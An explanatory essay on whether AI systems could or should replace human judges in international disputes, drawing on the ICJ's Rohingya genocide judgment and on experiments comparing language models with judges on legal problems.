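# Human Judgement and AI in High-Stakes International Disputes

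## International disputes and the reasons given for human judges

In international adjudication, a third party hears evidence and argument from two sides, at least one of which is a state, and makes a decision that binds both. So far the third party has always been a person or, far more often, a panel of people. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write text in reply to a prompt, have made it practical to ask whether the third party must be human. Many judges, arbitrators and scholars hold that it must, above all in disputes that are complex and politically sensitive. Assessing this claim requires knowing who decides such cases now and how many separate decisions one case contains.

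### Who decides now

The best-known body is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, which has sat in The Hague since 1946. Its fifteen judges come from different countries, serve nine-year terms and are elected by the governments whose disputes they may decide. Xinhua's *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice* (2026) explains that the UN General Assembly and the Security Council vote separately, by secret ballot, and that a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. In November 2026 each needed three rounds of voting to fill five seats.

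The International Court of Justice cannot take up a case on its own initiative, and it can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Its published answers to common questions list three ways to consent. Two states can jointly refer a particular dispute, they can both belong to one of the more than 300 treaties that send disputes about their meaning to the court, or each can make a standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance. *What is the International Court of Justice?* (2026), a Reuters explainer published in The Jerusalem Post, reports that only 75 of the UN's 193 members have made that declaration.

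A judgment of the International Court of Justice is final and binds the parties, but enforcement is weak. If the losing state doesn't comply, the winning state can go to the Security Council, which may decide on measures. The Council has never used that power, as Human Rights Watch notes in *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). States generally comply anyway, according to CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022), though some have ignored the court.

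States also sign treaties that promise to protect each other's investors. Most of these treaties let an investor with a grievance bypass the host state's courts, on the assumption that those courts might favour their government. The investor goes instead to arbitration, where private decision-makers whom the parties have agreed to use decide the case. Usually the investor appoints one arbitrator, the state appoints another, and those two choose a third, who presides (Dar and Praštalo, 2023, *The Investor–State Arbitration Legitimacy Crisis*). Only the investor can start such a case. Tribunals do not have to follow earlier decisions, and they have read the same kind of treaty clause broadly in some cases and narrowly in others.

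Human rights courts, such as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the Inter-American Court in San José, hear complaints from individuals against states, which the ICJ cannot do. They hear a case after the national courts have failed the complainant, and almost nobody can review their decisions. They also have very large backlogs, so the pressure to automate is probably greater there than anywhere else in international law.

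In commercial arbitration, two companies agree in their contract that arbitrators will settle any dispute, usually in private. The losing company may ask a national court to set aside (cancel) the award for a serious defect such as unfair procedure, but normally not for an error of law. If it refuses to pay, courts in most countries will seize its assets for the winner. Because the parties chose the procedure, the stakes are mostly money, and courts enforce the award, an objection to AI judges that is strong at the ICJ may be weak in commercial arbitration.

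### One case from filing to judgment

*The Gambia v. Myanmar*, which the ICJ decided on 19 November 2026, is highly sensitive politically. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of Rakhine State and into Bangladesh. The Gambia, a West African country that had suffered no injury itself, sued Myanmar under the 1948 Genocide Convention.

*ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, from the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), gives the timetable of the case. The Gambia filed it at the International Court of Justice on 11 November 2019. In January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence while the case went on. In July 2022 it rejected Myanmar's objection that The Gambia had no standing. Written pleadings lasted until December 2024, and eleven other states intervened to argue about what the Genocide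 Convention means. At the hearings, from 12 to 29 January 2026, the judges heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, then withdrew to deliberate.

*The internal working practice of the International Court of Justice* (Shi, 2005), a speech to UN delegates by the court's president at the time, describes how the judges decide a case. Each judge first writes a Note, alone, with a preliminary view of the whole case; some Notes run past a hundred pages. The court's staff translate the Notes between English and French and circulate them all at once. The judges then speak in reverse order of precedence and question one another until a majority view emerges. They elect a drafting committee, normally two judges from the majority plus the president. The full bench discusses the committee's draft paragraph by paragraph in both languages, then goes through a second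 draft page by page. Finally, each judge must vote yes or no on every operative paragraph. Shi said this process takes eight or nine months at most, but the Rohingya case took nearly ten.

In its 646-paragraph judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice decided many questions, and the judges divided differently from question to question. The votes below come from *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide keyed to the judgment's paragraph numbers.

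| Decision | What the judges had to settle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interim protection | Whether to give orders before hearing the full case | Orders to Myanmar in 2020, one of which it later breached by failing to preserve evidence |
| Jurisdiction and standing | Whether an uninjured state may sue | Yes: every party to the Convention has an interest in its observance |
| Evidence | How much weight to give witness statements and UN reports | Considerable weight to the UN investigators' statements and reports |
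| Facts | What soldiers did, where, and to how many people | About 10,000 dead; some 392 villages wholly or partly destroyed |
| Law | How to prove an intent to destroy a group | Intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it can coexist with other aims |
| Law applied to facts | Whether Myanmar committed genocide | Yes, 9–6 |
| Related duties | Whether Myanmar failed to prevent genocide, punish it and legislate against it | Yes, 9–6, 11–4 and 14–1 |
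| Incitement | Whether Myanmar directly and publicly incited private persons | No, 14–1 |
| Remedy | What Myanmar must now do | Investigate, allow safe return, restore property, compensate; the sum comes later |
| Wording | How to say all this in two languages | Drafting committee and full bench, line by line |

The chapter on applicable law takes up 23 paragraphs, while proof and factual evidence take 205 and the question of genocidal intent another 96. Much of the work lay in reading a very large record and deciding what to believe, and software could help with some of that.

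The decisive disagreement was a narrower one, over whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation for the violence. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that the court kept its demand for "fully conclusive" evidence. Nine judges thought the record met it. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) quotes the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, who listed the execution of men and boys, the targeting of babies, the methodical burning of villages and the attacks on people in flight, and said that these did not fit an intent to fight insurgents. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the majority also held that the violence went beyond anything an intention to punish the population could explain. The six dissenters had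 no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment was also a reasonable explanation. Fifteen experienced lawyers applied the same test to the same evidence and split over what was reasonable, and the first finding of genocide against a state depended on that question.

The wording of a judgment should be considered separately from its result. Shi observed that judges who agree on a result often disagree on how to reach it, and that an amendment that seems stylistic can change the meaning of a paragraph and reopen a point of law. Later courts will read the wording closely, and lawyers already expect this judgment to affect South Africa's pending case against Israel.

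### Assistance, drafting, full delegation

At London International Disputes Week in 2026, two law firms staged a debate on a motion to replace human arbitrators with AI. The tribunal called the question a false binary, according to SCC Online's *The Arbitrator Is Dead, Long Live the AiBitrator*. That criticism is reasonable, because AI can be used in a case at three different levels.

With assistance, the system helps and people decide. It might translate pleadings, sort witness statements by village and date, or find earlier judgments on a point. The ICJ's staff lawyers already do comparable work. According to Shi, they write research papers and edit texts, while the judges write their Notes on their own. With drafting, the system proposes a decision with reasons, and a human signs it, perhaps after making changes. At the ICJ, such a system would replace the drafting committee and possibly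 the judges' Notes. With full delegation, the system decides without a human.

Outsiders cannot easily enforce the line between AI that assists a judge and AI that drafts the decision. A judge who relies on an AI summary of 40 witness statements lets the system settle part of the facts, because the summary leaves things out. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports on a lecture by Eric Posner, a law professor there, who expects judges to use AI more and more behind the scenes without always admitting it. Judges may also accept a machine's answer because the machine is usually right, a tendency called automation bias, so a judge's signature on an AI draft does not prove that the judge would have reached the same result alone.

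### The claim, and five reasons for it

Some defenders of human judges support using AI to assist them. The legal scholars Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer, in Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025), welcome software that digitises files, applies time limits and groups repetitive complaints. They also accept tools that make recommendations, provided a human adjudicator can accept, reject or modify them. They oppose algorithms that predict whether a state has violated a treaty, and they call full automation "never appropriate". According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026), Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI can be invaluable for finding a way through the documents in a large fraud case but opposes using it to replace the judge.

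Those who argue for human judges say that a human must decide who wins and why, however good the software becomes. They would let software inform the decision only where the human can really reject its output.

People who say that humans must decide these disputes give at least five reasons, often in the same paragraph: humans judge better, humans can be checked and trusted, the law requires human judges, the losing side will obey only human judges, and people are owed a human judge. Different evidence bears on each reason, so a legal adviser who hears "this must be decided by people" should ask which one the speaker has in mind.

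The claim that humans judge better than AI depends on what AI can do when the claim is made. Sumption argues that judging cannot be reduced to logic, that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important", and that AI cannot empathise with people and their failings. Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, made a more technical argument in a lecture reported in Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*. She said that language models convert text into numerical tokens and do not reason as lawyers or judges do.

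The argument is older than language models. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there is nothing. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reported the question in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) in order to attack it. If McCarthy was right, human judges keep their advantage only until computers have been told enough, and experiments can track progress toward that point. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. If a model fails such a test, a later model may still pass it.

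It is hard to compare AI with human judges because hard cases have no agreed right answer. A machine that sided with the dissent in the Rohingya case would have agreed with six of the fifteen judges, and it is not obvious what would show that it had judged worse. AI also has to be compared with the judges and arbitrators who actually sit. Dar and Praštalo ask whether AI could rescue investor-state arbitration because they think human arbitrators helped cause its crisis. They cite a 2015 figure that the same group of people, all from Europe, the United States or Canada, appeared in one role or another in 55% of known disputes, sometimes as arbitrator in one case and counsel in the next. An arbitrator who hopes for another appointment has a motive to please the party that made the last one. They admit that there is no direct evidence of bias, but find the pattern of repeat appointments telling.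 They also doubt that a permanent court of the kind the EU proposes would solve the problem, since rich states and companies could lobby over who sits on it. Yet they also raise the issue of emotional intelligence, and ask whether a machine that only simulates intellect can decide alone.

The ability to check and trust a decision-maker depends partly on engineering and partly on institutions. An ICJ judge has a name, a public career, a published vote and, when dissenting, published reasons. Fikfak and Helfer worry that a system trained on past rulings will repeat them, and they want courts to tell the parties which tool they used and whether they followed its advice. Sharp was concerned about independence, because managers' goals may come to override the judges' constitutional role if courts buy and assess AI mainly for efficiency. Better methods for inspecting models would weaken this reason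 for using human judges, as would outside audits or public control over the systems. Frazier and Cox (2026), in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on Cox's work about AI in adjudication, say that judges also struggle to explain their decisions, especially when they are unsure what they ought to do.

The legal reason is the simplest to state. Treaties, statutes and arbitration rules determine who may decide a dispute, and where they require a human, even a perfect machine would be ineligible. States wrote those rules and can change them. A better machine might give them a motive to do so, but the legal reason would hold until they did.

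One argument for human judges is that people are more likely to obey them. Sumption predicts that people who lose a case will be less willing to accept the result if a machine appears to have decided it than if a human judge did. This matters more at the ICJ than in a national court, because an ICJ judgment has little backing besides its legitimacy, meaning the belief of the parties and the public that the court has the right to decide, even against them. *The collective drafting of a decision of the court*, a UN publication, traces that authority to the consent of states, the composition of the bench and the way the judges write together. Replacing the judges with AI would remove the last two.

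Human judges do not guarantee acceptance, though. The day after the Rohingya judgment, a Myanmar government spokeswoman rejected it, complaining that not all fifteen judges had agreed, according to Prothom Alo's *International court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). If Myanmar does not comply, the matter goes to the Security Council, where its partner China has a veto, as Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling 'Unfair'* (2026) notes. An AI system would not have produced a split bench, but Myanmar would surely have found it easier to attack. This reason for human judges rests on habit, so it may weaken as people get used to automated decisions or strengthen after a scandal.

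Some senior judges in London think acceptance of AI depends on the size of the case and on consent. In a May speech, Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court urged courts to write rules that accommodate AI before a "tsunami" of small and medium civil claims arrives from people without lawyers (Briggs, 2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives. Six months later, in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) in Sydney, he said AI will inevitably decide some cases in some fields. According to MLex, he added that it must not do so without the parties' fully informed consent.

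The claim that people are owed a human judge is of a different sort, and Weizenbaum gave it its purest form. He conceded to McCarthy that computers can make judicial decisions, some of which may even be correct, but argued that they ought not to be given the task because they would decide on grounds that no human being should accept. Posner, who is sceptical that AI will displace judges, takes a similar position on cases so evenly balanced that either result would be defensible. In such a case, he said, he wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about it afterwards. Greater accuracy would not defeat this reason, because it does not depend on the machine being inaccurate. It would fail, however, if someone showed that there is no duty to provide a human judge, or if the person owed that duty waived it, as Vos's consent rule in effect allows.

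An argument that human judgement is owed must also identify who it is owed to. A prisoner who complains to the European Court of Human Rights is an obvious candidate, but a mining company suing a government over a licence is much less so. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, both parties were states. The Rohingya had the most at stake in how the judges reasoned, but they could not have brought the case themselves.

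## Testing AI against human judges on the same case

Of the reasons for keeping human judges, the claim that they judge better than AI is the easiest to test by experiment. Hard cases have no agreed right answer, so researchers give the judges and the AI the same file and change one fact at a time. For example, half the judges might read about a remorseful defendant and half about a defiant one, in otherwise identical files. If the two groups decide differently, researchers can tell that remorse influenced them, even without knowing the right verdict. The experiment doesn't show whether the law allows judges to consider remorse.

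A human judge can take part only once, because a judge who saw both versions of a case would notice the change. LLMs don't have this limit because, as Arbel (2025) points out in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a model accessed through its programming interface starts every session with no memory of the last one. A researcher can therefore assign the versions at random to thousands of sessions and compare the answers. These sessions show how consistently one decision-maker decides, as if the same judge heard the case repeatedly with no memory of earlier hearings, so they can't be treated as thousands of separate judges.

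Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers to students' questions about contract law without knowing which were by fellow professors and which by AI. According to Stanford University (2026), 16 professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons and preferred the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to their colleagues' about 76% of the time. They also flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often. This is good evidence that AI can explain settled law well, but weaker evidence about judging, because answering a student's question does not require ruling against anyone. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein also warn against treating persuasive legal prose as proof of the reasoning that makes a judgment legitimate.

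### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran's experiment with GPT-4o repeated an earlier study of human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. The researchers wrote short fictitious briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law. They created four versions of the case by independently varying whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether an earlier decision supported the trial court's ruling or went against it. Each judge saw one version.

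In Spamann and Klöhn's study, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Spamann and Klöhn also asked law professors to predict the result, and the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

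With only 31 judges, 15 or 16 for each defendant, the 45-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way, so the true effect of sympathy could be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. The effect is unlikely to be zero, but 45 points is too imprecise to quote as a measurement of how much sympathy moves judges in general.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same four versions of the case. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, which was the reverse of the judges' behavior. They describe GPT-4o as a formalist, meaning that it applied the stated legal rule without regard to sympathy, policy or consequences.

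In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the AI model Claude write and then lightly edited, Posner and Saran describe asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and telling it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o did resemble law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. The students also opened the documents in a different pattern from the judges and gave different written reasons, so they seem to have approached the task differently from the start.

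The judges may have had good legal grounds for giving the precedent little weight, since Spamann and Klöhn describe it as weak. GPT-4o's strong response to it could be a mistake in the other direction, so the experiment does not show that the judges disobeyed the law while the students and GPT-4o obeyed it. The judges' indifference to precedent was also not limited to Americans. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They again found no effect of precedent, and no difference between judges from common-law countries, where earlier cases are a formal source of law, and judges from civil-law countries, where codes come first. This sample is a better baseline than 31 Americans for an international court that draws its judges from every legal tradition.

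### A car accident

A war crimes appeal raises a legal question, but people may also pity or despise the defendant. For their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a drier problem from another experiment on judges. In that experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident.

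The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The experimenters told each judge to imagine sitting in a third state, Wyoming or South Dakota, whose courts choose the governing law differently. Wyoming has a clear rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser test, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

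The judges followed the law less reliably than most lawyers would expect. Klerman and Spamann (2024), the journal version of the study, reports that the judges followed Wyoming's clear rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's test less than half the time. Part of the reason for the second figure is that judges who should have applied South Dakota's test tended to apply the place-of-accident rule instead (Spamann and Klerman 2023, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*).

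GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in 100% of runs, against 52% for the judges. Because there were only two possible answers, random guessing would have been right about half the time. A judge who knew only the place-of-accident rule would also have been right half the time, by getting every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

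The gap is far too large to be luck, since the margin of error on the 52% is about 13 points with 61 judges. But the human study had been in circulation since 2019, so GPT-5 may have seen a description of it, or even the answers, during training. Federal judges would also normally have law clerks to research a point like this, whereas in the experiment they worked alone under a time limit. Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann, define an error as a departure from the law, and they concede that a departure "may not always reflect true lawlessness". This matters most in the South Dakota versions, where the legal test leaves the judge some discretion.

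The two experiments' results also differed on whether sympathy affects human judges. It made a large difference in the war crimes appeal, but Klerman and Spamann detected no effect in the accident case. In an early draft, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2019) did report that judges were more likely to choose the law that fully compensated the injured plaintiff. The evidence that judges are swayed by their feelings about the parties therefore depends heavily on the smaller study, of the war crimes appeal. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the wider literature and found that few experiments measure the effect of law directly, and that those few find it "puzzlingly weak". They also warn that much of the variation in judges' decisions has no known cause, and that a researcher could attribute it to law or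 to something else.

### Whether following the rule makes a better judge

These two experiments suggest that a party who wants the stated rule applied consistently should prefer the AI. Posner and Saran do not think this makes AI a better judge. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. Their evidence is that GPT-4o decides as law students do. In his 2026 lecture, the University of Chicago Law School reports, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges are better at judging than law students, then GPT-4o is worse than the judges too.

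That argument is too hasty. Judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses, running a hearing or spotting a weak argument without being better at keeping irrelevant facts out of a decision. The experiment measured only that last ability. Someone who thinks a defendant's likeability should not affect an appeal on a point of law will say the students did better here, and nothing in the data contradicts that. The result does not show which theory of judging is right.

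If the judges' departures came from wisdom, one would expect judges to be willing to defend them and to depart in similar ways on the same facts. In the war crimes appeal, the judges did not mention the factor that best predicted their votes, so neither the parties nor a higher court could have challenged it. In the accident case, the tilt towards full compensation is at least a policy that a judge could defend openly. Applying Wyoming's rule in South Dakota is much harder to defend. Posner himself told his audience that the judges in that experiment sometimes made factual or legal errors, so some of what looks like judicial discretion in these studies was probably confusion.

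There is still a good argument for letting judges depart from rules. People who write rules can't foresee every case, and a decision-maker who always applies a rule will apply it even where it makes no sense. But human judges can also follow a bad rule while trying to change it or limit its effects, which a vote to affirm or reverse does not capture. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, described how she does this in a conversation with the law professor Nancy Rapoport (Norton and Rapoport, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025). If the law compels a result that will set a bad precedent, she said, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may then announce the decision orally instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote that urges the higher court to reconsider. She also warns the lawyers early that they may get a result they regret, and suggests that they settle. An AI system could write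 the footnote, but neither experiment tested whether it would know when to push two parties towards a settlement.

The case for following rules is stronger in international disputes than in Norton's court, because states agree to be judged under law and can refuse to come back. Under its Statute, the ICJ can decide a case by what is fair instead of by law only if the parties agree. A government that had consented to judgment under a treaty would have a serious grievance if sympathy for the other side decided the case.

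The formalism that GPT-4o showed may be poorly suited to international disputes, though. An ICJ judgment formally binds only the parties to that case, and investor-state tribunals need not follow each other's decisions, so a system that treated an earlier award as binding precedent would misapply international law. Formalism also offers little guidance where a treaty promises only "fair and equitable treatment", because the tribunal must decide what that standard requires.

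It is also unclear how fixed the formalism is. The summary of the first study attributes it to GPT-4o's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot show that. Posner's lecture suggests that the training data is a likelier cause. He said that AI learns the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not the motives behind it. The judges in the war crimes experiment left sympathy out of their written reasons, and a model trained on thousands of such opinions will learn that sympathy never decides a case. If the training data is the cause, developers could train a model to behave differently. Models already differ on some legal questions. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* compares how models treat breach of contract and concludes that choosing a model is now itself "an exercise of legal judgment".

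### Judgements of what is reasonable

Many legal questions, such as whether a delay or a precaution was reasonable, have no rule to follow, and the answer depends on what people think. These questions are a useful check on the formalism finding, because a decision-maker that can only apply stated rules should do badly on them.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions with numerical answers to 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and to 500 people recruited online. The questions included how many weeks late a building project may reasonably run, how far over budget a $10,000 building contract may go, and how many days a government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half the people gave the reasonable figure and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times.

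The models' answers generally tracked people's. They differed enough for a statistical test to tell them apart, but they mostly fell within the range of human answers. Patel and colleagues also found three differences that matter for adjudication:

- The models' answers were more uniform than people's, and models sometimes treated a variable standard as if it were a fixed rule.
- The models leaned further towards the government and towards companies.
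- The models agreed most closely with respondents who were white, male, older and more educated.

Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and ask for more research. The design also put the models at a disadvantage, because the instructions included no facts about the case and required a number with no reasoning. A real tribunal would have a full record and would want a system that works through it before answering.

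How much the tilt matters depends on who the parties are. In an investor-state dispute, one side is a government and the other is usually a company, so a tilt towards both does not obviously favour either side. In a human rights complaint, where an individual faces a state, the same tilt would favour the state in every case. An institution that hears such complaints should test for the tilt before using a model, even if the model only makes recommendations.

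The uniformity could do less visible harm by hiding how close a case was. The ICJ's 9–6 vote in the Rohingya case showed that the question of genocidal intent was close, but fifteen copies of one model would probably have voted 15–0 one way or the other.

Arbel's results suggest that models have absorbed more than legal doctrine. He repeated three published studies of ordinary people's judgements, using models to simulate nearly 10,000 decisions. Legal textbooks teach that carelessness depends on weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The models, like ordinary people, gave more weight to whether others usually take the precaution. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, as people had in the original studies. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, exaggerating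 some effects and understating others.

A model that acts as a strict formalist in the role of an appeal judge can also reproduce the judgement of lay people when a researcher asks for that instead. The result seems to depend a good deal on the role and the question, as well as on the model. Arbel proposes that judges could consult models as a kind of dictionary of what people find reasonable, and would have to justify departing from it. He does not want models to make the final decision.

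### Writing the whole judgment

In the two Posner–Saran experiments, the AI answered a narrow question on a short file. A better test of drafting is to ask for a complete judgment and have the usual examiners mark it. Poland's Public Procurement Office did this in 2025 to find out whether AI could help the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over government contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) describes how three models took the Chamber's entrance exam under the same rules as human candidates.

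The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and then a written judgment on a set of facts, with a time limit of two hours. Human candidates who get that far also face an interview. Karp and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. They tested each model on its own and with a retrieval system, which searches a library of Polish statutes and rulings and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers.

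The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written judgment, where they cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued weakly. Karp and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam, but legal specialists found their written petitions incomplete or procedurally defective.

Karp and colleagues had prepared with five past exams, with satisfactory results. They also had an AI model grade the written answers against a reference answer, but its grades often differed from those of the official examining committee. An arbitral institution that saves money by testing an AI drafter with an AI marker may therefore approve a system that its own lawyers would reject.

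All these results are about models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced with stronger ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 from 2025. The older models' successes probably carry over to their successors. The Polish result shows that in 2025 good scores on legal knowledge did not guarantee a competent judgment, but it does not show that today's models would fail the same exam. On the choice-of-law problem, successive models moved consistently towards applying the rule without error. Posner and Saran leave open whether that means models are becoming better or worse judges.

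A more recent study, *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026), tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 could predict the outcome of every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The term began after the developers had released all four models, so none could have learned the rulings in training. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington found that the usual performance measures overstated how well they had done. A raw score can mislead because the Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so a program that always predicted reversal would score well without analysing any of the cases.

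### How many cases a test would need

An AI system that makes no mistakes on a proper test of *n* independent cases could still have an error rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the system errs in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets all *n* right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out an error rate if a perfect run would then have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives approximately 3/*n*.

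| Different cases decided without error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The ICJ has had about 200 cases since 1947. An AI that matched the court's decision in every one could still have a true error rate as high as 1.5%. Many of those cases ended before the court ruled on the merits. If half did, only 100 would be left for testing judgment on the merits, and that upper limit would rise to 3%.

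Even this is optimistic, because the ICJ publishes its judgments and a model's training data will have included them. A fair test would have to use new cases. If the court delivered five judgments a year and an AI system secretly decided each case beforehand, it would take 40 years to reach 200 cases.

The *n* in the formula is the number of different cases, so repeated runs do not increase it. GPT-5's perfect score came from one legal problem in eight versions. Running that problem a thousand more times would show how consistently GPT-5 handles it, but almost nothing about how GPT-5 would decide a dispute over a maritime boundary or an expropriated mine. Splitting a large case into separate questions, such as jurisdiction, facts and remedy, helps a little. But the answers are linked, so ten questions from one case provide less evidence than ten cases.

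A model that answers identical prompts consistently may still change its answer when the wording changes. Grimmelman and colleagues re-examined published experiments in which LLMs interpreted legal texts, and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often by enough to alter the outcome of the case. Their examples involved disputed meanings, where a model may only slightly favour one reading over another, whereas the accident problem had a definite answer. International disputes that reach judgment more often involve disputed meanings.

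The calculation also assumes that errors can be identified, and each of these studies used a different standard: the stated law, the examiners' marks, ordinary people's opinions, the experts' preference or the court's actual vote. A system could do well on one and badly on another. In the Rohingya case, if the question of genocidal intent had a right answer, either six or nine of the fifteen judges got it wrong, which is an error rate of at least 40% on the most important question in the case. If it had no right answer, no replay could count errors on it.

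This is a problem for defenders of human judges as well as for defenders of AI. Nobody has shown that an ICJ judge errs in fewer than 1.5% of cases, and there are too few cases for anyone to do so. Requiring an AI system to prove that figure before it decides a dispute sets a standard that no human judge has met. It would be fairer to compare the system with current judges on the same case files, using the same markers. That test would need far fewer cases if the gap in performance were large, but a great many if it were small, as it probably would be between a strong model and a good tribunal.

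Arbitral institutions are better placed than the ICJ to test AI against human judges on the same case. They have more finished cases, and because many awards are confidential, a model is much less likely to have seen them. With the parties' permission, an institution could reword the pleadings and evidence from old cases, swap the parties' nationalities, give the files to an AI system, and ask experienced arbitrators to choose between its award and the original without knowing which is which. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes something similar for judges, a secure testing environment that the courts control and can use to try out the most advanced models. Such a trial would suit disputes over sales contracts or construction delays but not genocide cases, because the ICJ has decided only a handful of those and its judgments are public.

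## Open standards, new law and political judgement

In the war crimes and car accident experiments, the models followed the stated legal rule more reliably than the judges did. A defender of human judges can accept those results and still object that the experiments tested the wrong kind of case. Governments seldom spend years litigating a question that their own legal advisers can answer. The disputes that reach an international court tend to be ones that no rule settles, so the judges must decide what a vague promise means, whether old law still fits, and how much they can ask of a government.

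### Filling in an open standard

An open standard is a legal test that leaves the decision-maker to fill in its content. Most investment treaties promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment" without defining it, so arbitrators have had to. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a dispute over a licence for a hazardous waste landfill, the tribunal read the promise as requiring a state to act consistently and with complete transparency. In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), over a gold mine planned near land sacred to the Quechan people in California, the tribunal required conduct that was "egregious and shocking", and the investor lost. Part of the difference came from the treaties, because the North American states had tied the phrase to the minimum standard that customary law gives all foreigners, but the words "fair and equitable" did not set either threshold.

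Tribunals apply open standards such as fairness to divisive political decisions. *International Investment Arbitration and the Search for Depoliticisation* (Landau, 2023) gives the example of Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company that challenged Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. The parties settled in 2021, before the tribunal had ruled on whether the phase-out was fair. In another case, the provincial government of Balochistan in Pakistan refused a mining lease in 2011 to Tethyan, an Australian company that had explored a large gold and copper deposit there. The mine had not got past the planning stage, but the tribunal held Pakistan liable for $5.9 billion, about a tenth of the country's annual budget.

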